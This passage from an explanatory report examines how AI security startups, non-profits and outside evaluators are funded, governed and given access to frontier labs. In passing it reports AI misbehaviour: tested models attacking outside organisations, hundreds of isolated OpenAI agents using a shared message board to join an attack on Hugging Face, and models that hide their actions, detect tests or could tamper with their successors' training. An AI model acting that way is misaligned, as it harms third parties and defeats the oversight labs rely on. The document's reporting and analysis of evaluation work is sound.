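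Customers may have judged that the error was easy to fix. They also had few alternatives, since only a handful of organisations can do this testing. The organisations that the models attacked were not Irregular's customers, so they had no contract to cancel. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how safely a company tests dangerous models.

Outside experts were harsher about how Irregular explained itself. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not say how many incidents occurred, and quotes a computer scientist who found "a lot of marketing spin" in its account. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its tests the same summer. It published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. A company with confidential clients can't easily do the same, and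 Irregular says it waited for its customers to make their own statements first. The institute also risked less by being open, because it had found no harm to anyone.

### Startups that sell to ordinary companies

Other AI security startups targeted the larger market from the start. HiddenLayer, in Austin, Texas, raised $100 million in September 2026 and will spend some of the money on protecting AI agents that write code (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Onyx Security, which sells companies a way to control their AI agents, raised $113 million at a valuation of about $640 million four months after its first public announcement (Dina, 2026, *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents*).

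Two more startups use AI to attack their customers' systems and find weaknesses before attackers do. RunSybil, whose founders include OpenAI's first security employee, raised $40 million in March 2026. Its investors include a fund that Anthropic runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures (Goldman, 2026). In December, Method Security raised $140 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion (Stanciuc, 2026). Thrive Capital co-led that round too.

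These four startups raised $393 million in under nine months, about as much as Convergent Research has secured for all its focused research organisations since 2021. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data* counts 175 AI security startups that together raised $8.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, an average of almost $49 million each.

Little of this money is likely to pay for protection against a state that wants to copy a frontier model. However, a good monitor for coding agents could be useful inside a lab, because agents write much of the lab's code. A customer that runs thousands of agents also gives the startup many real mistakes to learn from.

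Like Irregular, the Pittsburgh company Gray Swan tests leading models before their release, but it also recruits outsiders to attack them. In October 2026 it relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to make AI agents break their rules (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest brings in attackers who think differently from the company's own staff, and it pays only for attacks that work. It suits problems that people can attempt from a laptop, but is harder to use for hardware such as a sealed chip enclosure, because entrants would first have to obtain one.

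### When a larger company buys the startup

Few startups grow large enough to go public. Investors more often get their money when a bigger company buys the startup, and starting in 2024, large security vendors bought many of the early AI security firms. The prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and most of the dates come from a list by Security Careers Help, a website for security workers.

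| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Undisclosed |
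| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed |

An investor with 15 per cent of Protect AI would have received $97.5 million, nearly as much as an entire $100 million fund. The same stake in CalypsoAI would have brought $27 million, slightly less than it would in the hypothetical company with five labs as customers. Sales at these prices help a fund, but most would not be enough to make it a success.

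The acquired startups' products have mostly survived as parts of larger ones. Huang's *Agentic AI Security* reports that Protect AI's tools for attacking and monitoring AI systems are now part of Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. Check Point wanted to add Lakera's software, which blocks malicious instructions to AI models, to its own range. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundling AI Security* explains that bundling appeals to customers because they can add AI security to an existing contract instead of vetting a new supplier. Bundling can also bring a protection to thousands of companies much faster than a small startup could sell it. But the acquirer now decides what the startup's engineers work on, and it will choose work that helps sell its other products.

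Some research continued after the sales. In April 2025 a Cisco team led by Yaron Singer, a founder of Robust Intelligence, released a free language model for security analysts. In October 2025 Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute published an open set of tests for the models that power AI agents. Check Point had announced its purchase of Lakera only weeks earlier, so most of the work probably predated the announcement. It is less clear how much open research the teams from Protect AI and SPLX still do. Huang thinks buyers wanted research talent as well as products, which would give them a reason to continue some research. But a security vendor has little use for research on threats that its customers have not faced.

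Promptfoo makes software that developers use to test AI applications for weaknesses. Investors valued it at $86 million in July 2025. OpenAI later bought it to test agents on Frontier, its platform for corporate customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI also promised to keep improving Promptfoo's free open-source tool, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using models from several labs will start to prefer a tester that none of the labs owns.

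Founders who worry about a future buyer can release important code early under an open-source licence. A buyer can stop developing the code but cannot take back the versions that people already have. An early release makes the company somewhat less valuable to buyers, so investors may object.

### Specialist investors and incubators

A few investors and training programmes look for startups that would reduce serious risks from AI as well as make money. Juniper Ventures invests in young companies of this kind. Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact help founders start them. Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture firm also known as 50Y, runs a programme called 5050 that teaches scientists and engineers to become founders. Entrepreneurs First, which recruits people before they have a company and often before they have an idea, has run a group called def/acc for defensive technologies.

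A 2025 event at Entrepreneurs First shows most clearly what such programmes want. Two interns there, Prince and Josh, organised a 12-hour contest in which about a dozen teams built AI security products for £2,000 in prizes. More than 160 people registered, but the organisers wanted no more than about 30 in the room and interviewed the most promising applicants to find likely founders. Each project had to contribute to AI safety or security and be "commercially viable and venture-scalable". The organisers opened with a talk on these two conditions and checked during the day that no team had forgotten either.

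The data limiter would meet the first condition but fail the second, because five customers are too few. A specialist investor can therefore choose the most useful ideas among those that could grow very large, but still has to turn down a device that only labs need. An investor who cares more about the device than about profit could fund it anyway, but would be acting more like a donor.

Specialist investors also lose influence as a company grows. Suppose one buys 7 per cent of a new startup. If the company later sells general investors new shares that give them 20 per cent of it, the specialist's share falls to 5.6 per cent, and another round of the same size reduces it to about 4.5 per cent. By then the investors with the most votes may have no particular interest in severe risks, so the specialist has to influence the company early, for example by helping to choose its first product and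 writing its purpose into its founding documents.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to postpone the choice between a company and a non-profit. Funders would pay for researchers to spend six months finding out whether their work could become a product. The money would then convert into shares in a new company if it could, or into a donation to a non-profit if it could not. He thinks the programmes at Entrepreneurs First, Fifty Years, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab already come close to this. The arrangement would help most when the number of customers is unknown, because founders who have already taken venture money have a strong reason to conclude that there are many.

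### The argument over commercial incentives

People who want more AI security startups usually cite funding first. Hobbhahn expects that organisations will soon be able to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research, in which AI systems design, run and improve tests. Donors could pay for some of this, but he thinks venture investors generally decide faster. A startup turned down by one fund can also approach many others, whereas a non-profit in this field may have only a few possible donors.

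The stronger argument for startups is that customers show them whether their product works. A researcher with a grant can spend three years on a monitor that no engineer would install because it raises a false alarm every ten minutes. A startup would find that out in its first week with a customer. It would also see how thousands of real agents go wrong, which few outside researchers can.

This helps with severe risks only if the lessons carry over to them, and Hobbhahn says almost his whole case depends on that. He expects powerful future systems to resemble current ones enough that tools built for current agents will still be useful. He also thinks some everyday problems are similar to the severe ones. For example, software that stops an agent from emailing a bank's customer records to a stranger could be adapted to stop one from copying model weights. He would still leave AI governance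 and highly theoretical research to non-profits or governments.

Critics reply that customers pay to solve the problems they have now. Suppose a startup has ten engineers and two projects to choose from. One would reduce the false alarms that a bank keeps complaining about. The other would catch an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing, a problem no customer has seen yet. The bank's contract is up for renewal in March, so the engineers work on false alarms. In April another bank wants a better dashboard. After three years the company has an excellent product and still hasn't started the second project, although nobody decided to drop it.

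Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and gives two examples. A company that sells safety tests may find that labs will pay more for tests of their models' capabilities, or for training tasks that improve those capabilities. A company with a good safety tool may find that the labs are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems have little in common with the labs' problems. Each step can be plausibly excused, for example by saying that the extra revenue will pay for more safety work later. Hobbhahn admits he worries about deceiving himself in this way.

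Funders steer non-profits too. A non-profit that depends on three donors will tend to propose what those donors like, and may never find out whether anyone else wants it. Non-profits are therefore not neutral, but donor pressure is less harmful than commercial pressure, because a donor in this field is usually trying to reduce severe risks, though they may be wrong about how, whereas a bank that buys a monitor is not. Donors can also learn from users without requiring the non-profit to sell anything, for example by making a grant conditional on two labs installing the tool.

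Supporters also argue that failure is easier to see in a startup, because a company with no customers closes, while a useless research programme can continue for years on renewed grants. However, a closure shows only that the company could not sell its product. A monitor bought by thousands of companies would look like a success even if any clever agent could easily evade it.

Others accept that a startup may have to change direction and consider it worthwhile. One reader replied to Hobbhahn that founders should first build whatever sells, then return to the harder problem with more money and a large team. Prince and Josh make a similar point with a formula, impact equals magnitude times direction, and complain that safety researchers think too much about direction. By the same formula, a large company pointed in a useless direction has no impact, and one that helps labs build more capable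 models faster may have a negative one. Returning to the original problem is also hard, because by then the company has sales staff, customers and investors who joined it for the product that sells. A chief executive who moved 50 engineers to something with five possible buyers would have to explain the decision to all of them.

### What evidence there is of drift

Critics most often cite Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to put safety first and which now competes to build the most capable models. Its defenders answer that the company does a great deal of safety research and has more influence over the industry than any non-profit. A lab that needs billions of dollars for computing faces much stronger pressure than a company that sells monitoring software, so Anthropic's history is weak evidence of how a small security startup would behave.

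Irregular is a closer example, but the evidence is mixed. It still does the frontier testing it began with, and its plan to sell to ordinary companies was public by 2025, so carrying out that plan would not be a change of purpose. However, Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that the company now helps labs train their models to be safer and better at defence. This is close to the shift from testing models to improving them that Hobbhahn warns about, but it could equally be valuable safety work. An outsider would have to see the training tasks to know which.

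The acquisitions show that AI security startups often lose control of what they work on, but most of the companies in the table already had ordinary businesses as their customers, so they had little frontier work to abandon. The startups that raised the most in 2026 also targeted ordinary businesses from the start. Venture funding may therefore affect which companies exist more than it changes what existing companies do.

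Nobody appears to have followed a group of these startups over time and compared them with non-profits that set out to solve the same problems. Such a study would record what each organisation promised at the start and how many of its staff were still working on that three years later. It would have to include organisations that closed, since a study of survivors would miss every startup that refused to change direction and ran out of money.

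Until someone does that, a founder can at least consider what customers are likely to complain about. If fixing those problems would also improve the product's defences against a state hacker or a deceptive AI agent, pursuing growth will mostly improve security too. A company selling intrusion detection for AI servers might be in that position. A company selling data limiters to only five labs would also get useful complaints, but it should probably look for a different kind of investor.

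## Non-profits that become public benefit corporations

In early 2026 two AI safety non-profits, Apollo Research and Luthien, moved their work into public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are for-profit companies that can sell shares, but whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. Both organisations wanted to raise money and move quickly, as a startup can, without letting customers and investors divert them from work on severe risks. The law does little to prevent such diversion, so founders have to write most of the safeguards themselves.

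### What Delaware law requires

Many American companies register in Delaware, which created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The code does not specify how much weight each should get.

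The test for directors is lenient. A decision passes if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board closes a research team that costs $2 million a year and spends the money on sales. If the directors studied the figures and believed a richer company could do more good later, a court would very probably accept the decision.

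Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company's intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. A former donor cannot sue on this ground without owning shares. The legal scholar Gad Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that there are no reported suits of this kind in Delaware.

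Directors must report on the public benefit at least once every two years, but only to shareholders. A charter can require more, such as a published report or certification by an outside body. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter had special voting rules for certain amendments and mergers, but Delaware has since removed them. Unless the charter requires more, the board and the holders of a simple majority of votes can now drop the public purpose and turn a PBC into an ordinary company.

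A public benefit corporation therefore permits its directors to put a mission ahead of profit but hardly obliges them to. The permission also adds less than founders often think. Weiss points out that directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already justify safety spending as good for the business in the long run, and that courts seldom second-guess them.

The wording of the purpose makes some difference. Professor Dammann, a corporate lawyer at the University of Texas, told the technology site Engadget that a company with a very broad purpose can defend almost any decision. "Making AI safe" would be such a purpose. A company that promised to test frontier models for deception and publish the results would find it much harder to justify not doing so. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Professor Dorff of UCLA adds that the company's private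 documents, such as its charter and its agreements with shareholders, matter most.

### Apollo Research

Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It started in London in May 2023 under a *fiscal sponsor*, an established charity that legally hosts a project with no charity of its own. The sponsor was Rethink Priorities, an American research non-profit that hosted at least six other projects that year. Apollo's donors gave to Rethink Priorities, which assigned all of the money to Apollo. Apollo Research (2023) explained at the launch that its sponsor's charitable status let it take tax-deductible gifts immediately.

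Apollo Research told donors early on that it planned to become a PBC. Its mid-2023 funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, said that it planned to do so within a year and might take money from "highly aligned investors". It expected the change to help it grow faster and depend on a wider range of funders. It also had trouble matching the labs' pay. Apollo budgeted $150,000–250,000 a year for each new researcher, including computing and overheads, while by its account Anthropic paid software engineers in London £250,000–420,000 before shares. A PBC can make up some of the difference by offering shares.

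Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor because labs wanted more testing and research than a non-profit could easily supply. The change took two and a half years instead of one. A project inside a charity cannot simply change its legal form, so the founders need a new company, which has to acquire whatever it wants to keep using. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, then bought it from the non-profit at that price. It did not disclose the price in the announcement.

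The new company then raised a seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable sale of shares. Fifty Years led the round, joined by Juniper Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. The money is for a new product team, separate from the research staff, that builds tools for companies to monitor their AI coding agents. Apollo continues to test models for the labs, and philanthropists still pay for some of its research and its work on AI policy.

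This split should help donors see what they are paying for, but a research grant now goes to a company with shareholders, who gain if the research improves the product. A donor can deal with this by requiring Apollo to publish the results, or by paying only for work that the product team would not otherwise fund.

As its main safeguard, Apollo has designated the third and sixth seats on its board as *mission seats*, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The board had three seats in January 2026, so he had a third of the votes. If it grows to six, the two mission directors will still have a third.

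Apollo had not decided exactly how the non-profit would continue, but said the remaining funds would go to the non-profit's existing mission, for example by helping other groups learn to evaluate AI models or by supporting research on scheming. Four months later, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), testing models was still central to its research, alongside the new monitoring team. It is too soon to tell whether the company will drift from its mission.

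### Luthien

Luthien, a much smaller organisation that works on safety tools for coding agents, converted mainly to save time. It had won a place in the January–April 2026 group at Seldon Lab, a startup incubator that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also says that grant-makers moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, and that it was still waiting for the US tax authority to let donors deduct their gifts. Apollo had avoided that wait by using a fiscal sponsor.

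An incubator's entry rule is a weak reason to choose a legal form that may last for decades. But companies were adopting coding agents quickly, and a safety tool released after they had settled on other products might have found few users. Converting is also much simpler for a young non-profit with few assets than for an established one.

Luthien gave its two founders a special class of shares that carry seven votes each. Suppose the founders begin with all the shares and the company sells new investors 20 per cent of itself in each of four rounds. The founders would then own about 41 per cent of the company but cast about 83 per cent of the votes. They keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one-eighth of the shares, unless they agree to give up the extra votes in a later deal.

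Multiple-vote shares protect the mission only while the founders want to protect it. If they get tired, fall out or receive a very good offer, the same votes let them sell over everyone else's objections. Both founders have signed pledges to the mission, but Luthien does not say who could enforce the pledges.

Luthien's charter addresses this problem by providing for a mission director, whom a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" would elect, much as an outside trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. Luthien has put off the appointment without a deadline so that it can adapt the arrangement as it grows. Apollo's mission director can be outvoted, but he can see the board's papers, ask questions and object, while Luthien has no mission director to do the same. Luthien's design may prove stronger if the company fills the seat, because an outside body would choose the director. The founders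 will find it easiest to fill the seat before they have investors who might object.

### Why the company has to pay the charity

The ban on giving a non-profit's surplus to private owners also covers its property, and it still applies if the non-profit becomes a PBC. Dorff told Engadget that a non-profit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. Delaware's code also forbids a non-profit corporation without shareholders from merging with a PBC, which rules out one shortcut.

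Suppose donors gave a charity $3 million to build testing software, and the software is now worth $2 million. The founders set up a company, keep 60 per cent of the shares and sell 40 per cent to investors. If the company took the software for free, the founders would gain $1.2 million and the investors $800,000 from gifts meant for the public. If the company paid the full $2 million, the charity could spend the money on the same purpose again.

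The founders have a conflict of interest in such a sale because they ran the selling project and own part of the buying company, so they gain from a low price. An outside valuation like Apollo's reduces this problem, especially if someone at the charity with no shares in the company approves the deal. Publishing the price and how it was set would let donors check it too.

Even an honest valuation may leave out much of what the donations created. A research group's most valuable assets are often its staff's skills and contacts at the labs. The charity does not own these, and employees are free to work for the new company. Donors might feel they got a poor bargain, even if the sale is lawful, when they have paid for three years of training and the charity receives a modest sum for some code.

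The problem was harder in OpenAI's conversion, because its non-profit controlled the business and had a claim on future profits from AI that did not yet exist. Dorff doubted that any sum would let the non-profit do its job without that control. The non-profit kept control, at least on paper, and about 26 per cent of the company. A charity that takes shares instead of cash keeps some influence, and can sue to enforce the company's public purpose if it holds at least 2 per cent of the shares. However, shares in a small startup may become worthless, whereas cash can pay for research immediately.

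Luthien says it had no intellectual property to transfer, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the PBC when they set it up. This works if the earlier non-profit owned nothing of value, but it would not work for a charity that had paid employees to write software, since the charity would normally own what they wrote.

### What donors can object to

A donor's position depends mostly on the gift agreement. Luthien says it contacted all its supporters and settled each case separately. Suppose a foundation gave $500,000 for published tests of deceptive AI, and the charity has $200,000 left when the staff move to a company. The foundation can insist that the $200,000 still go to such tests, or ask for it back if the agreement allows. It cannot normally reclaim the $300,000 that the charity spent as promised, or demand shares in the company. If it believes the company paid too little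 for the charity's software, it can complain to the state attorney general, who oversees charities.

Donors who object to companies on principle have even weaker grounds for complaint. One of Apollo's early donors wrote in 2023 that he would prefer a non-profit to a company that sold audits. But Apollo had already told donors about its plan, so a donor who gave anyway could hardly claim to have been misled, though he could stop giving.

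American courts have not settled whether donors can challenge a non-profit's conversion. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, sued over its conversion and asked for up to $150 billion to go to its charitable side. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached and so left him no charitable trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public (2026). In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The case therefore left open whether donors may bring such challenges, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, but it suggests that they should raise objections promptly.

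Attorneys general can do more, but they have many charities to watch. California's attorney general got OpenAI to agree to safety conditions before letting it convert. A conversion the size of Apollo's is unlikely to get as much attention, so the original gift agreement matters more.

### Whether mission directors can resist pressure

Weiss accepts that board seats and votes matter, but argues that money, computing power and key people often matter more. A company with six months of cash left has to keep its investors happy regardless of its charter. A large technology partner can withhold computing power, and a founder whom everyone considers essential can threaten to leave.

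Weiss's main example is OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The non-profit's board used its legal power to fire him. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then announced it would hire him, and almost all the staff threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

Investors can sway even a director who cares only about the public. In a simplified example from Weiss, releasing a product now would do 5 units of good, and adding a safety feature first would raise that to 15. The investor will stop funding the company unless it releases the product now. The director agrees, because closing down would do no good at all, and the public gets 10 units less than it would have with the safety feature. If the unsafe version would instead do 5 units of harm and the safe one 5 units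 of good, the director refuses and the company closes, so the public avoids the harm but never gets the safe product.

Outside directors may also make worse decisions than founders. A founder who has worked on a test for two years can usually judge better than a part-time director whether a shorter version would miss something. A director may block a harmless change out of suspicion or allow a harmful one out of trust. Weiss adds that investors may want a lower share price in return for accepting unusual controls, a cost that ordinary startups can bear less easily than famous ones. Apollo's oversubscribed funding round suggests that it could find investors willing to accept its terms, though several of those investors specialise in this kind of company.

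Apollo is less exposed to outside pressure than OpenAI in that it does not need billions of dollars for computing, but more exposed in that only a few labs have the models it most wants to test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, though they can pay it for the work itself. This stops a lab from buying influence through shares, but a lab can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

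The legal scholars McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, agree that PBC status alone does little, but they have more hope for arrangements that change who chooses the directors. Foundations own many companies in Denmark, and studies generally find that these companies perform about as well financially as others. Evidence on their social effects is thinner but suggests they do at least as well. These results are encouraging, though an established Danish manufacturer that funds itself from its profits is under much less pressure than a startup that has to keep raising money.

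Formal controls also give directors bargaining power, which Weiss's example leaves out. A director who can block a deal can ask for better terms, such as another month of testing, instead of having to accept the deal or close the company. An investor who would lose a lot if the company closed may agree. The control is worth having even if the director would never block the deal, provided the investor is not sure of that.

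### When a buyer wants to end the research

A hypothetical Delaware PBC has three directors: a founder, a partner at the venture firm that led its seed round, and a mission director. The founders own 45 per cent of the shares, investors 35 per cent and employees 20 per cent. A security vendor that wants the company's monitoring product offers $120 million in cash for the company and would close its research team. If no shareholder has special payout rights, the founders would receive $54 million and the investors $42 million.

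A merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of the shareholders' votes. On the three-member board, the investor's director supports the sale and the mission director opposes it, so the founder has the deciding vote. The special mandate lets the mission director oppose a profitable deal with little fear of a lawsuit, but the director still has only one vote.

The shareholder vote matters if the founders disagree with the board, for example because the founder on the board has changed sides or left. With one vote per share, investors and employees together have 55 per cent of the votes and can approve the sale against the founders' wishes. If the founders' shares carry seven votes each, as at Luthien, the founders have 85 per cent and can stop it. The investors may have separate rights to block some deals or to force minority shareholders to join a sale, so the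 founders need to check those rights as well as the share count.

The courts would probably accept either decision. Directors who decide to sell an ordinary Delaware company may have to take the highest bid, under a rule from the 1986 Revlon case. Dammann is fairly confident that this rule does not apply to PBCs, which would leave the board free to refuse a buyer who would end the research. Dorff warns that nobody has tested this in court. If the board accepts the offer, a shareholder with 2 per cent of the shares could sue, but would have to show that no sensible person could have approved it. Donors and the charity that sold its software for cash would have no vote.

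The mission director could block the sale alone only if the charter or a shareholder agreement required that director's consent. Weiss notes that startups routinely give investors such vetoes, so founders could give one to a mission director too. Apollo has not announced one, though it said in January that it was still working on further safeguards. A veto would not stop a majority of shareholders who could replace the mission director or amend the charter before selling. Even Anthropic's trust has this weakness, since a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

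A buyer might avoid a merger by hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft each did with an AI startup in 2024. A veto should therefore cover exclusive licences and sales of major assets as well as mergers, but it could not stop engineers from resigning to join the buyer.

Money may decide whether the sale goes ahead. Suppose the company has five months of cash and its investors refuse to provide more if the sale fails. Blocking the sale would then close the research team anyway, along with the product. The mission director's position is much stronger if donors have promised to pay for the research. A team of 15 at $250,000 each costs $3.75 million a year, so $7.5 million would fund it for two years while the company looked for other investors.

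Founders can also prepare for a sale they cannot prevent. When a charity sells its software to the new company, it can keep a permanent licence to use the research tools and publish what it finds. If a buyer later closed the research team, the charity could hire some of the researchers and continue the work. To do so, it would need its own board and enough money, and it would have to remain a working organisation after the original conversion rather than just hold funds.

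## Access to the labs and independence from them

Apollo can choose its own directors and investors, but it can't test an unreleased model unless a lab lets it. Other outside bodies depend on the labs too. Engineers designing a data limiter need to know how a lab's network is laid out, researchers studying break-ins need records of real incidents, and anyone who builds a protective device needs a lab willing to install it. Outside bodies therefore have to stay on good terms with the labs while being willing to report things the labs would rather keep quiet.

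### How outsiders get in

The simplest way to get access to a lab is through a contract. The lab pays for a test or a device and supplies what the job requires, as several labs do with Irregular. The lab also decides how much the outsider sees and for how long.

Both sides of a research agreement hope to learn something. Apollo and OpenAI, for example, have worked together to test whether a training method stops models from scheming. But such agreements can severely limit what the outsider may tell the public. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tried out its early methods on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and that nobody should call this work an audit.

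Governments are in a stronger position to ask for access, because a lab that refuses may face legislation. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release, but under voluntary agreements.

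In 2026 OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside its offices. The best-documented case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its plans to prevent a repeat were adequate.

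In November OpenAI agreed to further placements with METR, Apollo, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give enough detail to compare the terms of their placements with those of METR's summer investigation.

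| | METR, summer 2026 | Transluce, from December 2026 | Apollo, announced November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Six days | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them |
| What OpenAI may take out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
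| What the evaluator may say about the limits | The scope and terms in outline | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

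The right to describe these limits seems to help evaluators get more access. OpenAI first planned for METR to visit for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. A lab has a reason to share more if it knows readers will learn what it withheld, though OpenAI may have wanted a thorough investigation anyway.

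The right to redact also gives a lab considerable control over what outside evaluators publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let it publish 30 word for word. METR paraphrased some of the others and says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Transluce faces a stricter limit. If it finds something alarming about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

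### Who could punish an unwelcome finding

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Its money comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. A lab that dislikes a report therefore can't cut METR's funding, but it can stop giving METR access and free computing. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing during its six days at OpenAI.

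In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR admits it was aware that it might discourage labs from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting. It stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators are as candid, but the same worry must affect any who hope to be invited back.

Refusing payment from labs is also expensive. Barnes, who leads METR, says it has to compete with labs' pay using donated money, because it needs people who understand the latest safety research and many of them could work at a lab.

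Apollo Research asks labs to pay the market rate for its evaluations, because it wants evaluators to earn a living from their work as they do in established industries. Under its published norms, Apollo accepts no fee that depends on the result, and nobody with a financial interest in a lab may work on that lab's evaluation. A displeased lab can still hire another evaluator, and Apollo would then lose both the income and its access to that lab. Apollo's best protection is having several customers. It ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, according to *About Apollo*, and the monitoring tool it is building could bring in money from other companies.

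The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, develops standards for auditing AI companies but does no audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI accepts donations from current and former lab employees below executive level. Labs can do little to punish AVERI because it doesn't need their models, but its donors have more power over it. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that audits would check, so it might stop giving if AVERI found those standards too weak. A lab employee who owns shares in the lab might also prefer gentle audits, though one person's gift is easier to replace.

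Labs also pool money for outside research. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million. In December 2025 the fund announced over $5 million for 11 projects, an average of at least $450,000 each, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo as a recipient, for work on detecting scheming by AI agents. Only the month before, Apollo had published its rule against separate grants from labs it evaluates. Because the grant came from a pool rather than a single lab, it may comply with the letter of the rule, but some of the pool's money came from companies Apollo tests.

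Pooled funding makes it hard for one lab to punish a grantee, because the others would have to agree. It gives less protection to research that embarrasses all the labs, because they decide together whether to put in more money. The fund is also less separate from the labs than it used to be. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the labs' own Forum now manages the fund directly.

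For an organisation that tests unreleased models, losing access is usually worse than losing a fee, because a donor can replace the fee but can't provide the model. METR's policy therefore removes the smaller threat, the loss of a fee. An evaluator can reduce the risk of losing access by agreeing with the lab, before work starts, on access to several models or for a fixed number of years, so that the lab can't respond to a bad report by immediately ending the arrangement.

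### Apollo's argument for testing during development

In autumn 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing only the finished model is too late, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. It gave three reasons. Labs often use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned one could, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Much of the danger depends on the lab's monitors and procedures, which someone testing only the model cannot see. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

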